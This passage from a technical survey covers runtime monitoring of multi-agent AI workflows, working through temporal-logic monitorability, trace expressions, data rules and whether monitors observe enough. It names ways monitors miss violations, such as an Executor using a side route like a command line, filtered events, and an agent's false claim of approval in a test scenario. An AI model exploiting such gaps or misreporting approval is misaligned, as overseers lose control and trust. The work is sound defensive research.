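*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) gives a theoretical basis for this approach. Every rule has a smallest safety property that contains it and a largest co-safety property inside it. Monitoring the safety property detects exactly the violations that a monitor for the original rule could report, and monitoring the co-safety property detects exactly the satisfactions. Both properties are monitorable even if the original rule is not.

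For R1 ∧ R2, the smallest safety property is R1 alone. The largest co-safety property is empty, because no finite trace can confirm R2. The team can therefore tell before the run starts that its monitor may report a breach but will never report success. Once R1 can no longer be violated, the monitor cannot report a breach either, and it stops without a verdict.

### Adding a deadline

R3 replaces "eventually" with "within five events", which makes the rule a safety property and allows a monitor to report late answers. But the monitor also flags agents that are slow but correct. For example, a Reviewer that answers every request after six events satisfies R2 but violates R3. With a longer deadline, the monitor flags fewer slow Reviewers but takes longer to raise the alarm when a Reviewer has stopped working. Every deadline has this problem, because any safety property that detects missing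 answers forbids something that R2 allows.

Another weakness of counting events is that if nobody sends anything after the Operator's request, the count never reaches five and R3's monitor stays undecided. A real-time deadline solves this, for example an answer within 60 seconds: G(request → F≤60 answer).

*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines verdicts for such rules. The monitor receives timestamped events and the current time, so a verdict can change even when no new event arrives. Sixty-one seconds after an unanswered request, the verdict is "violated" even if the request was the last event.

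Someone therefore has to query the monitor between events. To avoid needless queries, Grosen and colleagues calculate the shortest time until each final verdict could come. In one of their examples, an event b must occur between times 20 and 40. After some other event at time 5.1, a "satisfied" verdict is at least 14.9 time units away and a "violated" verdict at least 34.9. Under the team's 60-second rule, a violation is at least 48 seconds away when a request has gone unanswered for 12 seconds. The time to "satisfied" is infinite, since a later request could always go unanswered.

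When a rule includes real-time constraints, whether a program can decide its monitorability depends on the type of timed automaton used to express it. A timed automaton has clocks that its transitions can test and reset. Grosen and colleagues prove that weak and strict monitorability are decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata, which accept a run according to the set of states it visits infinitely often. Both are undecidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata.

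The difference arises because the procedure needs one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. Changing the acceptance condition of a deterministic timed Muller automaton produces an automaton for the negation, but for some nondeterministic timed automata no such automaton exists. Without an automaton for the negation, no general algorithm can compute the correct verdicts.

The 60-second rule is one of the decidable cases. A single clock that measures the age of the oldest unanswered request is enough, because one answer satisfies R2's formula for all earlier requests. Rules in metric interval temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the LTL operators, are an intermediate case. The logic includes negation, so a program can compute the verdicts, but Grosen and colleagues leave open whether strict monitorability is decidable for these rules.

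### Treating the conversation as finite

The proof that R2 never gets a verdict relies on infinite continuations. If every repair session ends, R2 is either true or false at the end of each one. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach to business processes, where each run should reach one of several planned end states.

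Their logic, LTL on finite traces (LTLf), has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them only up to the end of the trace. F answer then means that an answer comes before the session ends. At the last event, the strong form of the "next" operator X is false because no next event exists, while the weak form is true. If a session ends two events after an unanswered request, R3 is violated with the strong form but holds with the weak one, so the team has to choose which form R3 uses.

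While the session continues, the monitor gives one of the four verdicts that Winkler and colleagues also used. Two are permanent. The other two, "satisfied so far" and "violated so far", give the result if the session ended now. An ordinary finite automaton can compute all four without Büchi automata. The verdict depends on whether the current state is accepting and whether the automaton can still reach a state of the opposite kind.

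De Giacomo and colleagues also allow rules that refer to the verdicts on other rules. For example, a rule that the Executor must reverse the repair could take effect only after R1 is permanently violated.

The following trace shows both ways around the limit. The Operator requests plan B while plan A is still waiting for execution, and later repeats the request. The deadline is two events instead of five so that it fits the trace.

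| Event | R2, infinite trace | Answer within two events | R2, finite session |
|---|---|---|---|
| request A | undecided | undecided | violated so far |
| approve A | undecided | undecided | satisfied so far |
| request B | undecided | undecided | violated so far |
| exec A | undecided | undecided | violated so far |
| request B | undecided | violated | violated so far |
| reject B | undecided | violated | satisfied so far |

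The Reviewer violates the deadline rule at the fifth event, and answering at the sixth does not undo the violation. The conversation satisfies the finite version of R2 if the session ends after the sixth event, but not if it ends after the fifth. The four verdicts add little for R1, because "undecided" always corresponds to "satisfied so far".

Bauer and colleagues apply the same four verdicts to systems that run forever by treating each prefix as if it were complete. Amjad and colleagues object that the provisional verdicts can then be arbitrary. In their example, a light alternates between on and off, and the rule requires it to be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on when observation stopped.

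The method therefore needs a real end to the session, and someone has to decide when that is. In A2A, the caller learns from a task's reported state that the task has ended, so an agent that reports on its own task can influence when the monitor reaches a verdict. In the stateless Model Context Protocol (MCP), the developer has to define the session.

Suppose the team adds an event called close. If the Operator may send it at any time, the Operator can make the Reviewer violate R2 by closing the session immediately after a request. The team can prohibit this with a further rule:

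G(close → ¬(¬answer S request))

In words, nobody may close the session while a request is unanswered. This is a safety property, and a past-time monitor can check it by storing a few bits. But a Reviewer who never answers keeps the session open, and R2 remains "violated so far" indefinitely. A time limit on the whole session would prevent this, but slow sessions would then count as violations, as slow answers do under R3.

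## What monitor languages can and cannot express

R2 never gets a verdict in any language, because no finite trace can settle it. LTL cannot express R4 or R5. Richer languages can, but their monitors may need more memory as a run gets longer.

### Every second event

Suppose the Executor must send a status report at every second event, at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may send extra reports in between. The formula report ∧ G(report → XX report) is too strict, because an extra report at position 3 would oblige the Executor to report at positions 5, 7 and every later odd position.

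No LTL formula expresses this rule, as Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*. Let tᵢ be the trace that has i reports, then one other event, then reports forever. Wolper shows that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every tᵢ with i > n. The proof works upwards from the smallest parts of the formula:

- A letter depends only on the first event, which is a report in all these traces.
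- The connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine values that do not depend on i, so the result does not depend on i either.
- X f is true on tᵢ if f is true on tᵢ₋₁. Since f has one X fewer than X f, the claim about f covers tᵢ₋₁.
- G and U depend on the values of their parts on tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁ and so on. The values are the same from tᵢ down to tₙ₊₁, so a larger i changes nothing.

Any formula with n "next" operators has the same value on tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ when i is an even number greater than n. But tᵢ violates the reporting rule, because its one other event is at position i, while tᵢ₊₁ obeys the rule. So the formula does not express the rule. Adding past operators doesn't change this, because LTL with past operators defines the same sets of traces as LTL without them when formulas are evaluated from the start.

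A finite automaton can check the rule with three states: "the next position is even", "the next position is odd" and "violated". Regular languages are the sets of finite traces that finite automata can recognise. Regular expressions build them from single letters with union, concatenation and repetition (the "star"). LTL can define only the star-free languages, which can be built without repetition if complement is allowed instead. An automaton for a star-free language never needs to count in a cycle, such as odd, even, odd, even.

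Wolper extended temporal logic with an operator for each right-linear grammar. These grammars generate exactly the regular languages. Deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete in both the extended logic and LTL. Formulas could instead introduce a hidden proposition that alternates between true and false, but this makes the decision problem vastly harder. In practice, a team could have its message layer stamp each event as "even" or "odd", so that LTL can state the rule as G(even → report).

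### More executions than approvals

R4 requires that executions never outnumber approvals. No finite automaton can check it, for the following reason.

1. Suppose a monitor for R4 has N states. Consider the N + 1 prefixes that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, N approvals.
2. Two of these prefixes, with i and j approvals and i < j, must leave the monitor in the same state.
3. Let j executions follow. After j approvals this is allowed, but after i approvals it violates R4.
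4. The monitor is in the same state in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, and one of the two verdicts is wrong.

A single counter is enough to check R4, however. The monitor adds one for each approval, subtracts one for each execution, and reports a violation if an execution arrives when the counter is at zero. The memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unused approvals, and a 64-bit counter can count about 18 billion billion of them. R4 also covers R1, since an execution before any approval would mean more executions than approvals.

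*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) studies monitors that store whole numbers and perform a bounded number of steps per event. In one example, a server may issue a grant only if an earlier request matches it, and it drops all pending requests when it shuts down. The repair team could likewise reset its counter to zero when a session closes, so old approvals lapse.

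The number of counters a monitor needs depends on the rule. If counters can only be increased by one and tested for equality, R4 needs two, one for approvals and one for executions. If the team also requires that approvals never outnumber requests, the combined rule needs three. Ferrère and colleagues prove that for every k, some rule can be monitored with k + 1 counters but not with k. In ordinary computing theory, two counters can simulate any computer, but they are not always enough for a monitor because it has to process events as they arrive. If registers can also be added together, six are enough to monitor every computable safety property, although the verdict may come late.

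A team that wants to avoid counters can limit the number of unused approvals. With a limit of ten, a finite automaton with 12 states is enough, one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for "violated". The limit changes the rule, since an eleventh unused approval now counts as a violation.

R4 defines a context-free language, meaning one that an automaton with a stack can recognise. Such an automaton can also check nesting. For example, if the Executor delegates part of a repair to a helper, and the helper delegates part of that to another, the automaton can check that each helper reports back before the agent that delegated to it does.

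### Trace expressions

Trace expressions, developed for monitoring agent interactions, describe rules like R4 in a form closer to a protocol. Ancona and colleagues define them with six operators. In the list below, τ′ is what remains of an expression τ after it accepts an event e.

- ε is the empty trace. It accepts no events.
- ϑ:τ (prefix) is an event of type ϑ followed by a trace of τ. If e is of type ϑ, what remains is τ.
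- τ₁ ∨ τ₂ (union) is a trace of either side. If τ₁ accepts e, what remains is τ₁′, and if τ₂ accepts it, τ₂′.
- τ₁ ∧ τ₂ (intersection) is a trace that belongs to both sides. Both must accept e, and what remains is τ₁′ ∧ τ₂′.
- τ₁ | τ₂ (shuffle) is a trace of τ₁ interleaved with a trace of τ₂. One side accepts e while the other stays unchanged, leaving τ₁′ | τ₂ or τ₁ | τ₂′.
- τ₁ · τ₂ (concatenation) is a trace of τ₁ followed by a trace of τ₂. If τ₁ accepts e, what remains is τ₁′ · τ₂. If τ₁ can already end, τ₂ may accept e instead, leaving τ₂′.

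The monitor stores the current expression and rewrites it after each event. If no rule applies to an event, the event is a violation.

The protocol for a single repair is request:(reject:ε ∨ approve:exec:ε). After a request, the monitor keeps the remainder reject:ε ∨ approve:exec:ε, which allows only reject or approve as the next event. The expression request:reject:ε ∨ request:approve:exec:ε describes the same two traces, but both halves accept the request, so the monitor must keep two remainders, reject:ε and approve:exec:ε. Ancona and colleagues therefore concentrate on deterministic expressions, in which all possible remainders after an event describe the same traces, so the monitor needs to keep only one.

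Expressions can refer to themselves, as long as every loop passes through a prefix. This is how they count:

A = ε ∨ approve:(A | (exec:ε ∨ ε))

Each approval adds one optional execution to the shuffle, and each execution uses one up. Ancona and colleagues use the same pattern for a stack from which nobody may remove more items than they have added. Unlike A, R4 must ignore requests and rejections. The filter operator ϑ ≫ τ applies τ only to events of type ϑ, so R4 is {approve, exec} ≫ A. The expression grows by one piece per unused approval, so it takes more memory than a counter, and it grows larger still unless the monitor simplifies τ | ε to τ after each execution.

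### The alternating bit protocol

Intersection and filters also make protocols shorter to write. In the version of the alternating bit protocol that Ancona and colleagues use, Alice sends Bob two kinds of messages, msg1 and msg2, which Bob acknowledges with ack1 and ack2. The protocol has three rules: msg1 alternates with msg2, msg1 alternates with ack1, and msg2 alternates with ack2. Alice starts with msg1. She may send msg2 before Bob has acknowledged msg1, but she may not send another msg1.

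With only prefix and union, a trace expression has to list every possible situation. Ancona and colleagues need six equations to cover these eight:

| Alice's next message | Missing acknowledgements | Events allowed now |
|---|---|---|
| msg1 | none | msg1 |
| msg1 | ack1 | ack1 |
| msg1 | ack2 | msg1 or ack2 |
| msg1 | both | ack1 or ack2 |
| msg2 | none | msg2 |
| msg2 | ack1 | msg2 or ack1 |
| msg2 | ack2 | ack2 |
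| msg2 | both | ack1 or ack2 |

It is hard to see the three rules in such a list. With intersection and filters, each rule gets its own equation:

- AltBit = ({msg1, msg2} ≫ MM) ∧ ({msg1, ack1} ≫ MA1) ∧ ({msg2, ack2} ≫ MA2)
- MM = msg1:msg2:MM
- MA1 = msg1:ack1:MA1
- MA2 = msg2:ack2:MA2

Suppose Alice sends both messages and Bob acknowledges only the second. The three parts then develop as follows:

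| Event | MM expects | MA1 expects | MA2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | msg1 | msg1 | msg2 |
| msg1 | msg2 | ack1 | msg2 |
| msg2 | msg1 | ack1 | ack2 |
| ack2 | msg1 | ack1 | msg2 |
| msg1 | accepts | rejects | ignores |

The last message is a violation, and the monitor can tell the team which rule Alice broke.

With k kinds of messages, a description that lists every situation may have to cover k · 2ᵏ situations, or 10,240 for ten kinds. A description that uses intersections needs only k + 2 equations. Using intersections adds no expressive power here, since a finite automaton can check the protocol. LTL can also state the three alternations in a similarly short conjunction.

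### Equal batches

Now suppose the team works in batches. The Operator sends all the requests, then the Reviewer approves each one, and then the Executor carries them all out. If a, b and c stand for request, approve and exec, the permitted traces have the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where n is the number of requests.

This language is not context-free. An automaton with one stack can compare approvals with requests by removing one item per approval, but the stack is then empty and there is nothing left to compare the executions with. Trace expressions can describe the language by intersecting two comparisons:

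- T = ({a, b} ≫ AB) ∧ ({b, c} ≫ BC)
- AB = ε ∨ a:(AB · b:ε)
- BC = ε ∨ b:(BC · c:ε)

AB requires as many approvals as requests, and BC as many executions as approvals.

The monitor for T reports some violations late. Consider the prefix aabc, in which the Executor starts work while one approval is still missing. No permitted trace begins this way. After aab, the first half of T expects another b, but its filter ignores c. The second half has seen one b, so it accepts one c. The monitor therefore accepts the execution, and this remains:

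({a, b} ≫ b:ε) ∧ ({b, c} ≫ ε)

The first half requires another approval and the second half forbids it. Any further event is a violation, but if no event follows, the monitor never reports a violation. The monitor has the same weakness as formula progression because it checks only whether it can take the next step, not whether a permitted trace still exists.

Ancona and colleagues repair the expression by fixing the position of the executions:

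- T₂ = (AB · C) ∧ ({b, c} ≫ BC)
- C = ε ∨ c:C

After aab, the first half is now b:ε · C. It cannot accept c, because b:ε cannot end before another approval arrives, so the monitor reports the violation at the execution itself. T and T₂ permit the same finite traces, so comparing only those traces would not reveal the difference. If the monitor is supposed to stop the Executor in time, only T₂ is suitable.

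### How trace expressions compare with LTL

Whether trace expressions are more expressive than LTL depends on whether infinite traces count.

Under the standard semantics, which includes infinite traces, LTL and trace expressions can each express properties that the other cannot. The LTL formula F approve requires that approval eventually comes, so it excludes the infinite trace in which it never does. A trace expression that allows every finite prefix of that trace to continue must also accept the infinite trace, because each step in it is permitted. Trace expressions can express aⁿbⁿcⁿ (equal numbers of a, b and c, in that order), which no LTL formula can.

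Under the three-valued semantics, trace expressions are strictly more expressive. LTL loses its advantage because no finite prefix shows that an approval will never come. Ancona and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has a trace expression that gives the same verdict on every prefix. They start with the three-verdict automaton for the formula and write one equation for each undecided state. For R1 there is only one:

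X = request:X ∨ reject:X ∨ approve:1

The constant 1 permits all traces, so the verdict after an approval is "satisfied". Since exec does not appear in the equation, an execution before the first approval is a violation. Translation in the other direction is impossible because the monitor for an LTL formula has finitely many states and R4 requires infinitely many.

Ancona and colleagues leave open exactly which languages trace expressions can describe.

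### Rules about data

R5 requires that the Executor carry out the plan that the Reviewer approved. If the team uses only plans A, B and C, LTL can state this with one formula per plan, such as G(exec A → O approve A). If a plan can be any text, no finite list of formulas covers every possible plan, so the rule needs a variable that stands for the plan.

First-order temporal logic adds variables and quantifiers to LTL. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, present a version whose quantifiers range only over the values in the current event, so the monitor never has to try all possible values. They developed the logic for monitoring Android apps, and one of their examples forbids an app to send text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. Because the contact list does not appear in the trace, a separate program looks up each number. A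 repair team could similarly call a program that checks whether a plan is on a list of low-risk repairs.

The logic has only future operators, so a version of R5 has to start from the request:

G(∀p:request. ¬exec(p) W approve(p))

In words, whenever someone requests a plan p, nobody may execute p until the Reviewer approves it. The monitor starts a submonitor for each requested plan. On the trace in which the Executor skips plan A and carries out the rejected plan B, which R1 to R4 all allow, the submonitors develop as follows:

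| Event | Submonitor for A | Submonitor for B |
|---|---|---|
| request A | undecided | – |
| approve A | satisfied, removed | – |
| request B | – | undecided |
| reject B | – | undecided |
| exec B | – | violated |

The submonitor for B must stay in memory after the rejection, because someone could still execute B. This version also misses the execution of a plan that nobody requested. The past-time formula G(∀p:exec. O approve(p)) detects this, and its monitor stores the approved plans instead.

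Bauer, Küster and Vegliach build their monitors from spawning automata, which treat each quantified part of the formula as a single letter and start a child automaton for every value that part applies to. In tests on random traces of 100 events, a progression monitor for one formula kept growing because it accumulated redundant copies of the same requirement, while the automaton-based monitor for that formula stayed roughly the same size.

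For some rules, including R5, no method can keep the monitor's memory from growing. Suppose the Operator has requested m different plans. The Reviewer may have approved any of the 2ᵐ subsets of these plans. Any two subsets differ in at least one plan, and executing that plan would violate R5 in only one of the two cases. The monitor therefore needs a different memory state for each subset, which takes at least m bits. In practice, the memory required is modest. If the monitor stores a 256-bit fingerprint of each plan, a million open requests take 32 megabytes.

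Variables also affect how early a monitor can give its verdict. A complete monitor would have to report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable, and Bauer, Küster and Vegliach prove that no program can do this for every formula of their logic. After one event, a violation of X φ is unavoidable exactly if φ can never be true, and no program can decide that in general. Their monitor is sound but may miss some final verdicts. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses the same argument for rules that do arithmetic on data, even if they only compare each value with the next one. These results don't affect the past-time version of R5, because its monitor only has to look up whether the plan the Executor is starting has an approval.

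### Trace expressions with variables

Trace expressions can also have variables. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Trace Expressions for Runtime Verification of Java-Like Programs*, use a binder, ⟨x; τ⟩. When an event matches a type that contains x, the monitor replaces x with the value from the event throughout the rest of τ. This makes it possible to write a protocol for any number of simultaneous repairs:

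R = ε ∨ ⟨p; request(p):(R | (reject(p):ε ∨ approve(p):exec(p):ε))⟩

Each request adds a copy of the single-repair protocol for its own plan, and R remains available for new requests. After "request A, approve A, request B, reject B", the remaining protocol simplifies to R | exec(A):ε, so the Executor may execute plan A, but executing plan B is a violation.

This monitor can discard rejected plans because it stores what the agents may do next and treats everything else as a violation. Its memory use grows with the number of unfinished repairs, not with the length of the trace. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues describe preliminary experiments in which the total running time sometimes stayed proportional to the length of the trace, provided the monitor simplified its expressions.

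The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) implements this approach. In *RML*, Franceschini (2020) gives the example of a program that must open a file before reading or writing it and may not use it after closing it. A variable holds the file's identifier, so the rule applies to each file separately. A compiler translates the rule into a monitor written in Prolog, and Franceschini tested such monitors on JavaScript programs that use files, stacks and queues. *RV4JaCa* (2022) applies RML to multiagent systems, including one that allocates beds, and uses variables to enforce the order of messages. *RV4Chatbot* (2024) does the same for chatbots. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) instead uses RML to define rewards for learning agents.

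Some data rules require a monitor to keep a growing list of past values. One example is a rule that no approval number may be used twice. Ferrère and colleagues show that if the numbers arrive in binary, no monitor with a fixed number of registers can check this rule in real time, even if it can add and multiply. A team can keep the list short by letting approvals expire, since the monitor can then reject an old number by its date.

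### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the team promises that the Reviewer will give the same plan the same answer, whoever requests it. If the Reviewer approves plan A when Operator 1 requests it in one session, but rejects it when Operator 2 requests it in another, the two sessions together break the promise.

No set of permitted traces can express the rule that a Reviewer must treat the Operators equally. A Reviewer who always approves plan A follows this rule, as does one who always rejects it, so the set must permit both approvals and rejections of A for each Operator. But then it also permits a Reviewer who approves A for Operator 1 and rejects it for Operator 2.

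Equal treatment is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of traces rather than on each trace separately. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes two ways to monitor such requirements. In the parallel model, a fixed number of runs advance together. In the sequential model, runs arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. The sequential model suits the repair team, whose monitor stores the answer to each plan and reports a violation when the same plan gets a different answer in a later session.

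The team could also join all its sessions into one long trace, which would turn this comparison into an ordinary rule about data. The monitor would still compare only actual requests. If Operator 2 never requests plan A, there is no record of how the Reviewer would have answered. To find out, the team could submit the same plan under both names.

Confidentiality is harder to monitor. Suppose a supplier can see some of the team's messages but must not learn whether a repair concerns a secret machine. For every run with a secret machine, there must be a possible run with an ordinary machine that looks the same to the supplier. If the monitor has not yet observed such a run, it cannot report a leak, because a matching run may still occur. It cannot confirm confidentiality either, because the next secret run may have no match.

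*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this with generators, functions that construct the missing runs. For the repair team, a generator would produce every run that is possible with an ordinary machine. If none of them looks the same as the observed secret run, the monitor has proved a leak. If the generator also produces runs that the real system cannot, the monitor may miss a leak but never raises a false alarm. If the generator omits a possible run, an alarm may be false. Bollig treats confidentiality as a model-checking question, so that approach also relies on a model of the system.

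Sometimes the monitor can construct all the relevant runs from the observed one. Suppose two Executors work on the same machine at once, and the team requires a result that they could have produced by working one after the other. An observed run has finitely many operations, so there are finitely many possible orders, and the monitor can check them all. Chalupa and colleagues discuss this requirement for shared data structures, where it is known as linearizability.

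### What could have happened, and how often

Other requirements concern the choices that agents had. Suppose the team wants every Operator to have some way of getting a safe repair approved, whatever the other agents do. The trace "request A, reject A" does not show whether this holds, because it could come from a Reviewer that would have approved a smaller plan or from one that would have rejected anything. Strategic logics, such as alternating-time temporal logic, can express the requirement, but checking it requires a model of the choices open to each agent at each point. If the agents are programs, the team can also restore a saved state and try a different message, but each attempt provides evidence about one alternative, and only a model can cover all of them.

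Checking a probability also takes more than one trace. Suppose the Reviewer may approve at most 1% of dangerous plans. A single decision, right or wrong, can't show whether it meets this limit. The team needs many cases whose correct answers it knows. If the Reviewer's true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be less than 5%. This estimate no longer applies if the Reviewer changes, for example when a developer replaces its language model. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) suit this kind of question because they output a numerical interval rather than a yes or no.

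### The weakest language for each rule

A single trace is the right kind of evidence for R1 to R5. For each rule, the table shows the weakest language from this section that can express it.

| Rule | Weakest sufficient language | Memory for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no execution before an approval | LTL (star-free) | 3 states |
| R2: every request eventually gets an answer | LTL, but no language gives a verdict | 1 state, always undecided |
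| R3: an answer within five events | LTL (star-free) | 7 states, and one more for each event added to the deadline |
| R4: executions never outnumber approvals | A counter or a context-free language | Grows with the logarithm of the number of unused approvals |
| R5: the executed plan is the approved one | First-order temporal logic or parametric trace expressions | One entry per unfinished repair, if each approval covers one execution |

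## What the monitor is able to observe

So far, every monitor in the repair example has received each event exactly as it happened. In practice, a monitor receives only what other software passes on. If that software leaves out a detail that a rule depends on, the monitor can't check the rule, whatever language the rule is written in.

### From a tool call to a proposition

Suppose the Reviewer is a program that approves a plan by calling an approval tool. In Ferrando's framework, the call passes through three steps before it reaches the monitor for R1.

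1. Interception: an adapter, which is code wrapped around the tool, creates an event. Its data might include the tool's name, the text of the plan, the Reviewer's credentials and whether the call has finished.
2. Selection: a projection keeps only the fields that this monitor needs. For R1, these are the tool's name and whether the call succeeded.
3. Translation: an abstraction turns the remaining fields into propositions. Here approve is true, and request, reject and exec are false.

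The second and third steps may also discard an event. Together they form the monitor's observation function, obs. For a trace τ, obs(τ) is the sequence of translated events that remain.

Someone has to decide when each proposition becomes true. Ferrando counts an approval only once the approval tool has finished successfully. But a risky action counts as soon as an agent attempts it, because a monitor can't prevent an action that is already complete.

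An adapter covers only the calls that go through it. In one of Ferrando's demonstrations, the program contacted its language model through an ordinary web client, so the framework recorded no model events. An Executor with a second route to the machine, such as a command line, could also start a repair without producing an exec event, and the monitor for R1 would not check that repair.

Interception adds little delay. In Ferrando's measurements, a trivial one-step workflow took 0.22 milliseconds without the framework and 1.33 milliseconds with the framework and one monitor. A call to a language model usually takes far longer.

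### The sufficiency condition

Let H be the set of traces that can occur in the team's system, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the monitor's question about τ, such as whether τ violates R5. Ferrando calls an observation function sufficient for b if, for all τ and τ′ in H:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

An exact monitor, which always gives the correct answer, exists if and only if the rule has the same answer for any two histories that the monitor cannot distinguish.

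- Suppose an exact monitor exists and two histories look the same to it. It receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer. Both answers are correct, so b has the same value on both histories.
- Suppose the condition holds. For each sequence w that the monitor can observe, choose any history τ in H with obs(τ) = w, and let the monitor answer b(τ). Every other history that produces w has the same correct answer, so the monitor is right whichever history occurred.

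If the projection removes the names of the plans, for example, these two histories look the same:

request A, request B, approve A, exec A

request A, request B, approve A, exec B

The first history satisfies R5 and the second violates it, so no monitor with this view can check R5. This view is enough to check R1, which depends only on whether an approval comes before the first execution. It would also be enough for R5 if each run involved only one plan, because then the second history could not occur.

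Whether the monitor observes enough also depends on which answers the team wants. Suppose another program marks each execution as authorised or unauthorised, and the monitor receives only these marked executions. The monitor can then determine whether a violation of R1 has occurred, but it cannot always give the correct one of the three verdicts, because before the first execution it cannot determine whether an approval has already permanently satisfied R1.

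The condition concerns only information and gives no method for building the monitor, which may still need growing memory, as it does for R4. Ferrando's software checks that a configuration is well formed but not that it is sufficient, so a person has to check sufficiency for each rule.

### A test across two systems

Ferrando tested the condition on an agent whose approval tool ran in LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, and whose tool for sending incident reports ran on an MCP server. A temporal monitor enforced the rule that every report needs an earlier approval for the same incident. A second monitor checked each report's destination and text.

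Seven scripted scenarios covered valid approval, missing approval, approval for the wrong incident, a mere claim of approval, a forbidden destination, secret content, and a valid report after a blocked one. They contained eight report requests, six unsafe and two safe. Ferrando ran all seven with three different views for the temporal monitor, which gave 24 decisions:

| View of the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports released, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
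|---|---|---|
| Both systems, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Both systems, identifiers erased | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

With the identifiers erased, the monitor released a report on incident B after an approval for incident A. The sufficiency condition predicts this error, because without identifiers that history looks the same as an approval and a report for a single incident. With only MCP visible, the monitor never received an approval, so it blocked every report. Since this meant it released nothing unsafe, a team that counted only unsafe releases would rate this view as highly as the full one.

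Ferrando chose the eight requests to cover particular faults, so the numbers do not estimate how often such errors occur in practice. Because the rule and the monitor stayed the same, the results show that the observation function alone can cause both false alarms and missed violations.

### Rules that count steps

Discarding events that seem irrelevant can change the meaning of a rule. For example, R3 requires an answer within five events of a request. If the Executor sends five status reports between a request and its approval, the approval is the sixth event after the request and violates R3. But if the projection discards status reports, the approval becomes the first event after the request, and the monitor reports no violation.

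Filtering can also make an old approval look recent. One of Ferrando's rules allows a fix only if an approval occurred at most six steps earlier. In a test with an approval seven steps old, the monitor correctly blocked the fix. If filtering had removed one of the steps in between, the approval would have looked six steps old and the monitor would have allowed the fix.

Ferrando's abstraction avoids this for tool calls by replacing irrelevant calls with blank steps, in which every proposition is false, instead of deleting them. But the count still depends on which kinds of event produce a step, so a developer who adds a new diagnostic tool may cause violations of R3 without changing any agent's behaviour. If the team cares about time, a deadline in seconds is the better rule.

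### Statements and evidence

A monitor can be no more reliable than its propositions, so an Executor's claim that it has approval does not make the proposition `approve` true. In one scenario, the agent made this claim in its report request, and Ferrando's monitor correctly ignored it.

A monitor can still record such statements, as long as it keeps them separate from facts. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) does this for radio conversations between controllers and pilots. A pilot's confirmation of a descent has the form Says(pilot, …), while the proposition that the aircraft is descending comes from surveillance data. One rule requires the surveillance data to show the descent within a time limit after the pilot confirms it.

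The repair team could similarly define claims_approval, which is true when the Executor says it has approval. The rule G(claims_approval → O approve) would then detect false claims. The proposition approve must come from a source the Executor cannot write to, such as the Reviewer's own approval tool.

Even a source outside the agent's control can be wrong. In another of Ferrando's tests, the function that checks reports for secrets wrongly labelled a secret report harmless. The temporal monitor received only this label and would have released the report. The second monitor read the text itself and so blocked the report.

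### Propositions about free text

A program can check some propositions just by comparing fields. For R5, it can compare a fingerprint of the executed plan with a fingerprint of the approved one, and it always gets the same result for the same two plans. But if the Reviewer writes "fine by me, once the valve is shut", someone or something has to judge whether this is an approval.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a labelling function, which may be a classifier or a language model, to map the conversation so far to the propositions that are now true. They prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct if the function never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one. TemporalGuard, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes, also turns messages into propositions and checks past-time rules against them.

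With imperfect labels, small error rates can add up. Suppose a classifier decides for each message whether it is an approval, and is wrong 2% of the time. Twenty messages precede an execution, and none of them is an approval, so R1 is violated. The monitor misses the violation if the classifier mistakes even one of the twenty for an approval. If its errors are independent, the probability of this is:

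1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that one of the twenty messages is a genuine approval. The monitor raises a false alarm only if the classifier misses that message and labels the other nineteen correctly, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.014. With the same 2% error rate, the monitor therefore misses a third of violations but raises a false alarm in only 1.4% of compliant conversations.

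Errors within a conversation are probably not independent, since an unusual writing style could mislead the classifier repeatedly. The probability of a missed violation could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if the errors always occur together, to 40%, if no conversation contains more than one error. The team can reduce this probability by applying the classifier only to the Reviewer's messages. If the Reviewer wrote four of the twenty messages, the probability with independent errors drops to about 8%. Requiring the Reviewer to press an "approve" button would remove this source of error.

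Luvini and colleagues measured how much the labels matter in practice. They first tested the monitor's logic on 1,495 artificial situations with known answers, and it gave the correct verdict every time. They then ran the whole system, including speech recognition and a language model that turns transcripts into propositions, on three hours of real radio traffic with 12 violations. The formulas and recordings stayed the same while the language model changed. The published rates correspond to these counts:

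| Language model | Violations found, of 12 | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with written reasoning | 7 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 26B, with written reasoning | 4 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4 | 6 | 0.36 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. Twelve violations are too few to rank the models reliably, but the differences between them are large for a system whose temporal logic produced no errors in testing.

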